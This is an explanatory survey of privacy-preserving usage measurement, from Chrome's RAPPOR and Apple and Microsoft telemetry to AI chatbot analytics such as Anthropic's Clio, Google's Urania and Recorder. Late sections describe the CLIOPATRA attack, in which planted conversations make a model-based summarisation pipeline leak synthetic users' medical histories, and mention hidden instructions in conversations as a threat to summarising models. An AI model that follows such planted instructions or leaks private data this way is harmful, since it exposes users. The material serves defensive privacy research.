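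The user's device applies k-ary randomized response to each character, choosing among 94 printable symbols and leaving spaces unchanged. The remote model then repairs the damaged text and carries out the task. The method relies on common words being easier to repair than rare ones. A model can guess a damaged "doctor" from its context, but usually can't determine which of several similar surnames was the original.

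The researchers tested this on 1,304 medical records and 10,000 Enron emails, using GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B to make the repairs. The table gives GPT-4o mini's results on the medical records.

| ε per character | Characters left unchanged | Ordinary words restored | Sensitive words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 4.7% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 61% | 42.9% | 6.0% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 70.0% | 17.9% |
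| 6 | 81% | 83.1% | 33.9% |
| 7 | 92% | 92.5% | 74.1% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 96.9% | 91.1% |

Batan Arachchige and colleagues recommend an ε of 5.5 for GPT-4o mini. At that setting, summaries of the repaired records scored about 80% for similarity in meaning to summaries of the originals. The model restored sensitive words at close to the rate expected for strings of random characters, and asking it to try again raised the rate only from 17.9% to 19.3%.

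The formal guarantee is very weak, however, because 5.5 is the ε for a single character. By composition, the total ε is 33 for a six-letter word and 1,100 for a 200-character prompt. The protection comes mainly from the difficulty of guessing rare words, and it shrinks if the reader has a list of patients or employees to check against. The protection also depends on the model repairing the text, so the researchers advise choosing ε with a strong model in mind. GPT-4o mini is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and anyone who keeps the damaged text can try again with a better model.

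The method hides the wrong information for usage statistics, because a developer that links prompts to accounts may already know who the user is, and the sensitive fact is often the subject of the conversation. A model can recover words such as "chemotherapy" from context. Reducing the prompt to a category first allows a single small ε to cover everything the report reveals about that conversation.

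### Missing users and imperfect labels

None of these simulations used a stream of chatbot conversations. The Taobao clicks are probably the closest substitute, but they cover only three days. In Ren and colleagues' synthetic streams, the software chooses again at every step who answers yes, so nobody has lasting habits or a project that ends. Real usage may also jump when a developer releases a new model, whereas a sine wave changes smoothly.

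The simulations also start from correct answers, such as a taxi's recorded location, so they leave out the classifier errors that can badly distort a count of fraudsters.

People who opt out cause a similar error. Suppose 1% of users ask about a sensitive subject, and half of them turn telemetry off, compared with 10% of everyone else. The share among users who still report is then 0.56%, and adding more users will not correct this error.

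One experiment in *PLDP-IDS* comes close to this problem. Du and colleagues divided 120,000 simulated users into four groups with different privacy settings and different true answers. When the groups' shares of one answer differed from the average by up to 20 percentage points, the squared error of a method that pooled all the reports grew 23-fold. The error of their bias-aware method started slightly larger but grew about 3.4-fold. This method can adjust for differences between groups because every group still sends some reports, whereas people who opt out send none.

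## Deployed systems: telemetry in Chrome, Windows and Apple devices

Between 2014 and 2017, Google, Microsoft and Apple each built LDP into software that millions of people use. Their engineers faced problems that the simulations leave out, such as answers that nobody could list in advance and counts that change slightly every day.

### RAPPOR: turning a web address into noisy bits

Google's *Learning Statistics with Privacy, aided by the Flip of a Coin* (October 2014) announced RAPPOR as a way to find bugs and protect users' security. One of its first uses was to find out which home pages Chrome browsers had, because malicious software often changes this setting without the user's permission.

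A home page can be any web address, so a report cannot have one bit for every possible answer. RAPPOR's row of bits is a Bloom filter, which can represent a string of any length. In the home-page collection, the row had 128 bits, and two hash functions determined which bits the browser set to 1.

A row of 128 bits allows only 8,256 patterns of this kind. Google wanted to check for 8,616 addresses, so some had to share a pattern. To tell them apart, Chrome permanently assigned each browser at random to one of 32 cohorts, each with its own pair of hash functions. Two addresses that share a pattern in one cohort almost always have different patterns in the others. Each browser sent its cohort number without noise.

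The browser then adds noise in two stages. In the first, permanent stage, it keeps each bit with probability 1 − f and otherwise replaces it with a fair coin flip. It stores the resulting row of bits and reuses it until the home page changes. In the home-page collection, f was 0.75, so coin flips replaced three-quarters of the bits on average.

The browser generates new instantaneous noise for every report. For each stored bit, it sends a 1 with probability 0.75 if the bit is 1 and with probability 0.5 if it is 0. Without this second stage, the browser would send the same 128 bits every day, and anyone who saw them could use them to track the browser.

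Two home pages can differ in at most four positions, two for each address. In the stored row, each of these positions can favor one address over the other by a factor of at most (1 − f/2)/(f/2), which is 5/3 when f is 0.75. The stored row therefore has

ε = 4 ln(5/3) ≈ 2.04.

Someone who collects every report a browser sends can learn at most the stored row, so an ε of 2.04 bounds the lifetime privacy loss for a home page that never changes. A single report contains both kinds of noise and has a lower ε of 0.53.

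### Working back to the addresses

At these settings, a bit originally set to 0 arrives as a 1 in 59.4% of reports, and a bit originally set to 1 arrives as a 1 in 65.6%. Google's analysts use these rates to correct each bit's count in each cohort, as they would for a yes-or-no question, and estimate how many browsers set that bit to 1.

To work out which addresses produced those bits, the analysts list candidates and calculate which bits each one would set in each cohort. A regression method called lasso picks a small set of candidates that together account for the counts. An ordinary regression then estimates how many browsers have each of these addresses. The analysts discard any address whose estimate could easily be noise, using a stricter test when the list is longer.

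The browser never uses the candidate list, so Google can add a newly discovered malicious address and search old reports for it. This works only if analysts have the exact address and the address is common.

### What RAPPOR could find

Erlingsson and colleagues tested the full method on simulated data, on programs running on Windows computers, and on home pages set in Chrome. All three tests used 128 bits and two hash functions.

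| Test | Reports | ε of one report | Lifetime ε for one value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1,000,000 | 1.07 | 4.39 | 47 strings detected, 2 of them false |
| Windows programs | 186,792 | 1.07 | 4.39 | 10 programs detected |
| Chrome home pages | About 14 million | 0.53 | 2.04 | 31 unexpected domains detected |

In the simulation, a few strings were common and many were rare. RAPPOR found all the strings with a share above about 1% and missed most of the rest. Its estimates for the common strings were good. The most common one appeared 49,884 times, and RAPPOR estimated 48,803, with a standard error of about 2,800.

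The Windows test sampled the programs running on 10,133 computers, collecting an average of just over 18 reports per computer. The researchers wanted to know how common one malicious program, BADAPPLE.COM, was, and estimated that it accounted for 2.6% of the reports, or 4,860, with a standard error of 1,212. If each computer reported the program at most once, nearly half of the computers were running it. The other nine programs that RAPPOR detected were ordinary Windows tasks.

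A security team could learn from this that it had a serious infection, but not which computers to clean, because even a report with both of BADAPPLE.COM's bits set had only about a 4% chance of being about that program. The ε of 1.07 covers only one program name. By composition, the bound for a computer's whole list of 18 names is about 19, so the test protected each name much better than the whole list.

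The home-page study used reports from Chrome users who had agreed to send usage statistics. The 31 unexpected domains were not all malicious, so the researchers did not name them. Fewer than 0.5% of the 8,616 candidates passed the statistical test, but those that passed accounted for about 85% of home pages.

Erlingsson and colleagues say that a domain needed more than about 14,000 browsers, or 0.1% of those reporting, to be detectable, and they call this figure optimistic. It is too low if each browser reported only once, because the formula that reproduces the standard errors in the other two tests gives a standard error of about 20,800 browsers here. If the same browsers reported many times, the fresh noise in each report would average out and the standard error could fall to about 5,100 browsers, which would make a floor of 14,000 plausible.

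They also give a rule of thumb that, in the best case at ε = ln 3, N reports can reveal about √N/10 different strings. One hundred million reports can reveal about 1,000 strings, and ten billion can reveal about 10,000.

### Time spent in Windows apps

Microsoft wanted to measure how many seconds people spend in each app. Because that number usually changes from day to day, the system rounded each count at a random cutoff, using a method from Microsoft Research, before looking up the stored answer.

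Simpler rounding can distort the average. If every device rounded to the middle of the hour and everyone used an app for 61 minutes, every report would be based on 90 minutes. Giving each device its own random cutoff avoids this, and Microsoft Research proved that doing so does not worsen the error bound for any single collection, however coarse the rounding.

The method can handle a person's age in days, which Erlingsson and colleagues gave as an example of data that RAPPOR would eventually expose. With the coarsest rounding, the device sends the same bit until the person's age passes the random cutoff, and then sends the bit stored for the higher value. The collector learns at most when the person's age passed the cutoff, without knowing what the cutoff is.

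Microsoft began using the system in the Windows 10 Fall Creators Update of 2017, starting with Windows Insiders, who test early versions. Devices reported every six hours, using stored answers with an ε of 1, and flipped each stored bit with probability 0.2 before sending it. Microsoft Research gives an ε of 0.686 for one collection with this extra noise, although its formula gives about 0.57.

Microsoft Research proved that the reports on all of a person's apps, however many there are, have a combined ε of at most 1.672 per collection. This holds because a person's total time in apps cannot exceed the six hours between collections. Without this limit, the ε of 0.686 per app would add up to 13.7 for 20 apps. A chatbot that reported how a user's time was divided among topics could use the same argument.

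### What the stored answers reveal

Over many collections, Microsoft guarantees only that a user is hard to tell apart from people whose rounded usage changes on the same days. Microsoft Research gives the example of one person who uses an app for 30 minutes on weekdays, two hours on weekends and six hours on holidays, and another who uses it for four hours on weekdays, ten minutes on weekends and not at all on holidays. The guarantee covers these two because their usage changes at the same times, but it does not protect either from being told apart from someone whose usage changes on different days.

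Microsoft Research checked how many people would share a pattern, using 31 days of data from 3 million users of two apps. For each app, more than 2 million users had a rounded value that never changed, so they all had the same pattern. But between 1% and 5% of users had a pattern that at most one other person shared. The collector could tell that these users were irregular, but not what they had been doing.

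Microsoft Research concedes that when a stored answer changes, the collector also learns for certain that the person used the app on at least one of the days. The random flips are meant to blur the timing, but they cannot hide a lasting change, because the collector receives a 1 only 20% of the time when the stored answer is 0 and 80% of the time when it is 1.

Longer stored replies would reveal more. Suppose a device divides usage into 32 ranges and stores a different 32-bit reply for each. If the collector learns from another source which range a user was in when one reply was sent, it can recognize that range whenever that reply recurs. Microsoft Research's solution is to send only a few of the bits, so that many ranges share a reply. A chatbot that stored a long reply for each topic would have the same problem, since one known conversation about an illness could expose all later ones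 about it.

These settings date from 2017. *DP-Cryptography*, a 2020 survey by Wagh, Machanavajjhala and colleagues, still listed Microsoft's and Apple's telemetry among the industrial systems using the local model.

### Apple's daily allowance

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would use LDP but did not say how much privacy loss it would allow. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked this out in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* by decompiling the code, watching it run, and editing its configuration files to see what changed.

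When a user typed an emoji or an unfamiliar word, the Mac added noise and stored the result in a database. Every 18 hours, it selected some of these records to send to Apple. The ε for each item was 1 or 2, which is within the usual range in academic work. The total ε was much higher because the software could send several items a day.

| Type of data | ε per item | Items allowed per day | Loss allowed per day |
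|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emojis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links to content inside apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lookup hints in Notes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

In practice, the privacy loss could not yet reach 16 a day. Links to content inside apps did not seem to work on Macs, which left a maximum of 6 on macOS 10.12.3. On iPhones running iOS 10.1.1, the maximum was 14 because that version allowed only one new word a day.

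The allowance renewed daily, and any unused part carried over. Someone who typed no emojis for 20 days could then send ten in one report by typing them in ten different languages. At 16 a day, the permitted privacy loss adds up to 5,840 a year, which makes the formal guarantee meaningless.

These privacy losses add up only if someone can link a user's reports. Apple's only public comments on its privacy budget at the time were that it limited the number of submissions, used no identifiers and periodically deleted the data from its server. Tang and colleagues agree that separating reports from their senders might reduce the privacy loss, and they recommend studying by how much.

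Tang and colleagues also object that Apple could change the limits on privacy loss without telling anyone. Between two versions of macOS, the allowance for new words doubled from one a day to two. A test version of iOS 11 raised the permitted daily privacy loss by at least 29, partly by collecting the names of websites people visited in Safari. Tang and colleagues called on Apple to publish the rate of privacy loss and let users adjust it. Apple has continued to use differential privacy, including for statistics about its Apple Intelligence AI features.

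### What Chrome's engineers learned

Google's own engineers were disappointed with RAPPOR for a different reason: in a substantial fraction of cases, developers could not get a useful signal from it. *PROCHLO* (Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) reports this from three years of use, during which dozens of engineers used RAPPOR for hundreds of purposes and it processed up to billions of reports a day.

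One cause was noise, which Bittau and colleagues say could hide something that up to a million out of a billion reports had in common. In theory, a billion yes-or-no reports at ε = ln 3 have a standard error of about 27,400. Bittau and colleagues found that noise in practice was about ten times the theoretical best, which would put the smallest detectable count at around 900,000.

Counting combinations required even more reports. To learn which of 100 operating-system functions each of 1,000 apps uses, so that they can retire old functions safely, engineers would have to count 100,000 combinations. By the √N/10 rule, this would require reports from a trillion users. Attaching the function's name to each report without noise would reduce the requirement to 100 million reports per function, but each report would then reveal with certainty that its sender had used that function.

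The other cause was that engineers could not read individual records to find out what went wrong, as they usually do when they notice something odd in a dataset. A RAPPOR report is a row of mostly random bits, and their existing tools did not work on it. Some users of test versions had agreed to send fuller reports, but these went through a separate system and were hard to match with the noisy ones.

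Bittau and colleagues still consider local noise well suited to finding the few most common values in a population, such as the hijacked settings that RAPPOR was first built to track. An AI developer could similarly expect to get a reliable list of the most popular uses but learn little about the rest.

### How Chrome dropped RAPPOR

The records of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, show that engineers replaced RAPPOR one use at a time. Holte's *Remove Safebrowsing Rappor support* removed it from the feature that warns users about dangerous sites. In *Log RAPPOR for the opener URL*, an engineer planned to collect some data through a newer system, URL-keyed metrics (UKM), which stores measurements with the address of the page they concern, and used RAPPOR only until that was ready. In July 2018, Kochi's *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code* deleted RAPPOR's counts for two web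 features because UKM had replaced them.

Version 74 of Chromium, from 2019, still contained some of RAPPOR's code. The best evidence for the code's final removal is a forum post, *Differential privacy code removed from Chromium*, which says the removal was finished in February, apparently of 2021. The post's author had found no announcement or explanation from Google. At about the same time, Google wrote that it had first used differential privacy in Chrome nearly seven years earlier and was expanding its use in other products, including Maps and Assistant.

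### Shuffling

Bittau and colleagues proposed a successor to RAPPOR that relies less on noise and more on keeping reports anonymous. Each device encrypts its report twice and sends it to an intermediary called a shuffler. The shuffler receives the sender's IP address but cannot read the report, because it can remove only the outer layer of encryption. It discards the IP address and the time of arrival, waits until it has a large batch, and passes the reports on in random order. The collector, which can remove only the inner layer, then reads the reports without knowing who sent them.

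An anonymous report can still identify its sender if its content is unique. Each report therefore carries a label, such as the name of the app it concerns, and the shuffler drops reports whose label is too rare. The shuffler adds noise to the cutoff because an exact cutoff could reveal whether a particular person's report had pushed the count past it.

The device can also protect hard-to-guess text by encrypting it with a key calculated from the text itself and attaching one share of that key. Identical texts produce identical encrypted versions, so the collector can group them and combine their shares. If it needs 20 shares to rebuild the key, it can read a jailbreak prompt that 5,000 people pasted, but not a message that one person typed. This does not protect text that an attacker can guess, because the attacker can encrypt the guess and check for a match.

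Shuffling improves accuracy because everyone else's false answers hide each true answer, so each device can add much less noise. In the example of 100 million accounts, suppose each device gives a false answer to the fraud question once in 20,000 times. The collector receives about 5,000 false yeses. That number typically varies by about 71, so the standard error is 71 accounts instead of 8,660, and the detection floor falls from 28,500 accounts to about 230.

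One person's answer changes the total by only one, which is hard to detect when the total varies by 71. Except in outcomes with a probability of a few in a billion, seeing the total changes the collector's odds about any one user by at most about 10%. Wagh and colleagues report that the error in a yes-or-no count of N users grows as √(log N) under shuffling, compared with √N under local noise.

The individual reports, however, are now almost always true, with a local ε of about 9.9. If 10,000 accounts commit fraud and the classifier is perfect, the collector receives about 15,000 yeses, two-thirds of them from fraudsters. If the collector knew which accounts had sent the yeses, it could flag them with 67% precision, and only the shuffler prevents it from finding out. If the shuffler shares its records with the collector, ordinary users have almost no protection either.

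Users therefore need a reason to trust the shuffler. An independent organization could run it, or the collector could run it in an enclave. The enclaves available to Bittau and colleagues had only 92 megabytes of private memory, far too little for a day's reports, and an observer could learn the new order by watching data move in and out. They designed a method that hides the order and processes about 3.5 times the volume of the original data, whereas an older sorting method would have processed 49 times the volume for ten million reports.

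Because the reports are anonymous, a developer also cannot easily link one account's answers over time to identify a patient or a fraudster.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation gives the collector a total without revealing any individual answer. For example, each device can split its answer between two servers run by different organizations. The servers count up to one billion and then start again from zero. To send a yes, which counts as 1, the device might send 700,000,000 to one server and 300,000,001 to the other. Each number looks random by itself. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and combining the two totals cancels the random parts and leaves the number of yeses.

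Each server can add a single random number to its total before sharing it, so the devices do not need to add noise. The published count is then differentially private even if one of the two servers is dishonest. At ε = ln 3, the standard error is about 1.8 accounts, close to that of a central system.

Bittau and colleagues preferred shuffling to joint computation for practical reasons. Systems based on joint computation may need devices to stay online through several rounds of messages, and some assume that a central coordinator follows the rules. These systems also give engineers statistics but no records to examine, a limitation that had frustrated RAPPOR's users. But Bittau and colleagues note that some of them may help keep out forged data, a problem their own design leaves largely unsolved.

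With secure aggregation, the servers may record which accounts took part, but neither server can read any individual account's answer. A developer could learn that 100 accounts were running a fraud but would have no individual reports to trace back to them.

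## Deployed systems: how AI developers measure usage

Chrome and Windows collected statistics about short values, such as a user's home page or the minutes someone spent in an app, but AI developers want statistics about free text. Apple's system for studying what people type into its AI features is the closest any large developer has come to collecting those with local noise.

### Apple: polling devices about prompts

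Genmoji, an Apple Intelligence feature, draws a custom emoji from a short description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple wants to know which descriptions are popular so that it can test its models on them. According to MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025), Apple's focus on privacy had made it hard to gather enough data to train those models. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, which Apple published in April 2025, describes how the company looks for popular descriptions without collecting any one person's.

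Only users who have agreed to share Device Analytics take part. Apple polls some of their devices at random to check whether a particular prompt fragment has been used on them. A device may send the true result, a different fragment chosen at random, or a report of no match. The response contains no IP address and no identifier that Apple could link to an account.

Apple sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use the same term before it can discover that term. It doesn't publish ε or the number of devices it polls, so it is hard to tell from the threshold how private one answer is. Suppose the threshold is 500 people and each device answers a yes-or-no question once. The standard error must then be about 152. If Apple polls 31,000 devices, it can use ε = ln 3 (about 1.1). With a million devices, ε must be about 3.8. With 100 million, it must be about 8.4, and the noise would make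 fewer than one answer in 4,000 false. Most of the protection would then come from anonymity, as with shuffling, and users would have to trust Apple to provide it.

Whole emails are too long and varied for this kind of polling. Apple instead generates many synthetic messages on a wide range of topics, such as an invitation to play tennis. It converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as language, topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of participating devices. Each device compares them with a few of its user's recent emails, picks the closest, and reports its choice with noise added. Apple learns which synthetic messages devices choose most often. It can use those messages to train or test its models, or it can vary them, for example by replacing tennis with soccer, and repeat the process.

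A language model can write far more synthetic messages than a person would, but an email on a subject that none of them covers still counts toward the nearest one. Each new round also starts from the messages chosen most often in the last one, so Apple gets more and more detail about common subjects and none about rare ones.

Apple planned to extend the method to Writing Tools, Image Playground and other features. Under its privacy terms of September 14, 2026, Apple can still collect aggregated trends about the content that Apple Intelligence processes for users who share Device Analytics.

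On the same day, Apple began asking for readable text to train its models. *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) reports that iOS 27 asks users during setup whether they will share their audio and text from Siri, Dictation and Translate. Apple had long collected this data from users who agreed, but it now also uses it to train its foundation models, the large models behind Apple Intelligence. AppleInsider, quoted in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026), called this a reversal. Apple said in 2025 that it did not train those models on users' interactions.

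Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 2026, lets the company keep recordings and transcripts for up to two years, or longer for the few that staff have reviewed. Apple labels them with a random identifier that changes several times an hour. A reviewer may also see the names of the user's contacts if a request depends on them. Noisy votes can rank popular prompts, but they can't show why the model answered one badly. Chrome's engineers had the same complaint about RAPPOR.

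### Anthropic Insights: a model reads the conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analyzes conversations on its own servers without adding noise. Claude reads the conversations so that no employee has to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights.

Claude first answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. The software then converts the answers into embeddings and clusters those that lie close together, dropping any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Next, a model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and short description, again without private details. A final pass audits the descriptions and deletes any that still contain private information. Analysts can browse what is left, from broad headings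 such as writing assistance down to thousands of narrow clusters.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic chats in several languages, each from a known category. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier. Anthropic estimates that about 10% cover several topics, but Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster.

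Clio's main advantage is that nobody has to write a list of topics in advance. In a sample of one million conversations, it found people asking Claude to interpret dreams, run tabletop role-playing games and model traffic flow. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about care for the elderly. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic's safety staff also use a version that links clusters to accounts.

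Tamkin and colleagues write that differential privacy is hard to apply to rich descriptions in ordinary language. They instead measured how well Clio protected privacy, and found no private information in the final clusters when they ran it on 5,000 conversations.

### Three outside studies

Anthropic (2026) reported in August on a pilot that let three outside groups use this system to study their own questions: a language technology lab at Stanford, a psychology lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026, but saw only categories and their sizes. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude.ai chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

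The Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved people giving Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. The Oxford group's early results link Claude's behavior to users' feelings, with users more positive when Claude was warmer. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. A developer could measure the Stanford figure with a noisy yes-or-no answer from each user, but the Oxford patterns depend on combinations of answers, which are much harder to estimate under local differential privacy.

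Nobody could check the categories against the conversations behind them, so leaving out the privacy noise did not solve the classifier problem. Anthropic's analysts deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside groups had to test theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chats that leans toward casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had distorted the answers.

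Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is. Asking what went wrong in each conversation will produce a fault for every conversation, including those where nothing went wrong. The prompts used to name clusters also favor clear descriptions of harm, so a label can sound worse than most of the conversations in its cluster. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends a classifier with fixed categories, which LDP also needs.

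Exact figures can also reveal counts that the system withholds. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system withholds the third category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic treats this as harmful only if it exposes something about an identifiable person or group. Differential privacy would add enough noise to the figures to prevent the inference.

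### CLIOPATRA and the privacy audit

Clio's clean result on 5,000 conversations came from ordinary traffic. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what happens when someone tries to make the system leak. They attacked their own copy of it, not Anthropic's live system, and the victims were synthetic users who discussed an illness with the chatbot. The attacker knew a user's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data.

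The attacker used only the published summaries and recovered the user's medical history in up to 65% of the target chats. When the attack extracted a disease, it was almost always the right one. The attack worked on fewer targets when the system analyzed more conversations, such as 100,000, but remained just as precise. The model that audits the summaries missed major leaks.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice but acknowledged the risk from such attacks. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and limits on who can use the system.

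For the August pilot, Anthropic also hired a team at Imperial College London to attack the data it was about to publish. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and could not identify any user. But it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

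Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical. It announces a study's dates only afterward, so an outsider would not know the study's question or when to plant conversations. The conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling and pass automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that the audit did not consider such an attacker.

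The sampling is a serious obstacle because an attacker can plant any number of conversations but cannot make a study select the victim's. If Claude.ai handled 100 million conversations during a study, a sample of 250,000 would have a 0.25% chance of including any particular one. This protection weakens if Anthropic takes larger samples or studies a small group of users. Imperial's team could not test planting in its audit because it worked from clusters that Anthropic had already produced.

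### Urania: adding noise to the clusters

Differential privacy would limit what the summaries reveal about one conversation no matter how many others an attacker planted, because the guarantee holds whatever the rest of the data contains. Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2025) built such a system, *URANIA*, using central differential privacy. Peter Kairouz worked on both *URANIA* and *CLIOPATRA*.

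Like Clio, Urania uses a model to summarize each conversation and then converts the summary into an embedding. It clusters the embeddings with enough added noise that no single conversation can move the center of a cluster very far. Urania also adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters whose noisy size falls below a threshold. A model then picks up to five keywords, from a list of about 200, for each conversation in a sample from each remaining cluster, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes each cluster's description from the most frequent keywords alone.

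This last model never reads a conversation, and differential privacy is immune to post-processing, so nothing the model writes can weaken the privacy guarantee. Knop and Liu (2025) point out in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that hidden instructions in a conversation therefore cannot make the model reveal private data.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats. They compared it with a simplified version of Clio, which they built themselves because Anthropic has not published Clio's code. The table gives the total ε for the cluster centers, cluster sizes, keyword counts and keyword list.

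| Total ε | Share of the Clio-style system's topics that Urania covered | Comparisons in which a language model preferred Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 64% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| No noise | 91% | Not tested |

The preference figures overstate Urania's quality. Liu and colleagues suggest that writing from keywords produces more focused summaries, and the model preferred Urania's up to 70% of the time with other keyword lists. But when the model scored each summary separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, so it was choosing between two poor summaries. The comparison also did not penalize Urania for the topics it had lost.

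Coverage fell mostly because the noisy clustering produced fewer usable centers. The number of clusters dropped from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues could not determine which topics disappeared, which is a serious drawback for a developer looking for rare misuse.

At a total ε of 17, the formal guarantee allows one conversation to change an observer's odds by a factor of up to 24 million. The guarantee covers only a single conversation, so someone who discusses an illness in ten has much weaker protection. A simple attack to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the comparison system, where 0.5 is random guessing. The gap is small, but a stronger attack might widen it.

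Google has continued to work on Urania. In June 2026, a Google engineer gave a talk, *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), about the operational challenges of using the system.

### Google's Recorder: classifying text inside an enclave

Urania protects what a company publishes, but the company still holds every conversation. Google addressed that problem in Recorder, a Pixel phone app that records and transcribes speech. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google learns what people record without being able to read the transcripts.

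Users take part by turning on a setting called "Improve for everyone". The phone encrypts some of their transcripts and uploads them with a list of permitted processing steps. A key service, itself running in an enclave, releases the decryption keys only to enclaves running those steps. Inside, Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, sorts each transcript into a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The enclave counts the transcripts in each category, adds noise and releases only the resulting histogram. In the example Google published, the privacy guarantee of ε = 1 covers everything a user contributes, not just each recording separately.

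If each of a million users contributed one transcript, the standard error could be about 1.4 people per category, compared with about 1,900 for optimized unary encoding with 100 categories.

Developers can also ask new questions, such as Lagzdin and Ramage's example of whether the user is frustrated. A second model in the enclave can check Recorder's summaries against the transcripts, which would be impossible with only noisy votes from phones. The system adds noise to the totals, so the privacy guarantee for one histogram holds for any question, even one aimed at a single person. However, ten histograms about the same users could bring the total ε to 10. Because the current system counts categories chosen in advance, it is no better than LDP at finding a use that nobody has thought of, though Google hopes to add private clustering.

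### Testing local noise on a published rate

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis, alongside *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes OpenAI's work with more than 170 mental health experts to improve the chatbot's replies. About 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicide or self-harm risk, and 0.07% of psychosis or mania, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI called the figures rough estimates.

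LDP could have measured the first figure. If a classifier reduced each user's week to a yes or no and every user reported once at ε = ln 3, the standard error would be about 24,500 people, so the estimate would usually fall between 1.15 and 1.25 million. A service with fewer than about 3.6 million weekly users could not do this, because a rate of 0.15% would fall below the detection floor.

Weekly tracking is harder. If ε = ln 3 has to cover a whole year and a different 1/52 of users reports each week, the standard error rises to 0.022 percentage points. OpenAI could still tell that the rate was well above zero, but a 10% fall from one week to the next would be only half the typical error in comparing the two weeks.

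As in the fraud example, the classifier could add more error to the estimate than the noise does. If it caught every real case but also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users, the measured rate would be 0.25% instead of 0.15%. That would add 800,000 people to the count, about 33 times the standard error from the noise.

LDP probably could not have discovered the category if OpenAI had not thought to ask about it. A noisy yes-or-no question measures only what it asks about, and a fixed list of topics might have counted these users under "health". The methods for finding common phrases would probably fail too, because people describe despair in many different ways. If 1% of the 1.2 million used the same phrase, that would be 12,000 people, but the detection floor is about 80,600 even when every user is asked about that one phrase.

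Apple's synthetic messages offer a better chance because they match by meaning rather than wording. Suppose a language model wrote 10,000 candidate messages, one of them about suicide, and every user's device voted at ε = ln 3 using optimized unary encoding. A candidate would need about 217,000 estimated votes to stand out from the noise. If most of the 1.2 million voted for that one message, it would clearly stand out. If they split evenly among 20 related messages, each would get only 60,000 votes and would probably go unnoticed. An analyst could add up the 20 estimates and see the total, but would first have to suspect that the messages were related.

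A system like Clio would probably find the category of conversations about suicide without anyone naming it in advance. If one conversation in 1,000 were about suicide, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 250 of them, enough for a cluster if the software grouped them together. The cluster's size would be a poor estimate of the true rate, for the reasons Anthropic gives. A developer could therefore use a system like Clio to find the category and then use LDP to track its size, without reading everyone's conversations every week.

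### What the richer systems require users to trust

| System | Who or what processes the raw text | Where noise enters | Can it find a use nobody listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's polling | The user's device | On the device | Only common ones close to a candidate |
| Anthropic Insights | Models on Anthropic's servers | Nowhere | Yes |
| Urania | Models on the company's servers | In cluster centers, sizes and keyword counts | Yes, but strong privacy loses most topics |
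| Google's Recorder | A model in an enclave | In the totals, before release | Not with fixed categories |

Apple's users have to trust that their devices add the promised noise and, if that noise is weak, that Apple keeps their answers anonymous. Anthropic's users have to trust the company's storage and staff, and a series of models that must all leave out private details. Urania replaces trust in those models with a mathematical limit on what the published summaries can reveal, but users still have to trust whoever stores the conversations.

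Recorder's users have to trust AMD, which makes the enclave's chips, and the outsiders who inspect Google's published code. Lagzdin and Ramage say their guarantees are subject to known weaknesses in current enclaves, so a hardware flaw could expose transcripts that the mathematics is not designed to protect.

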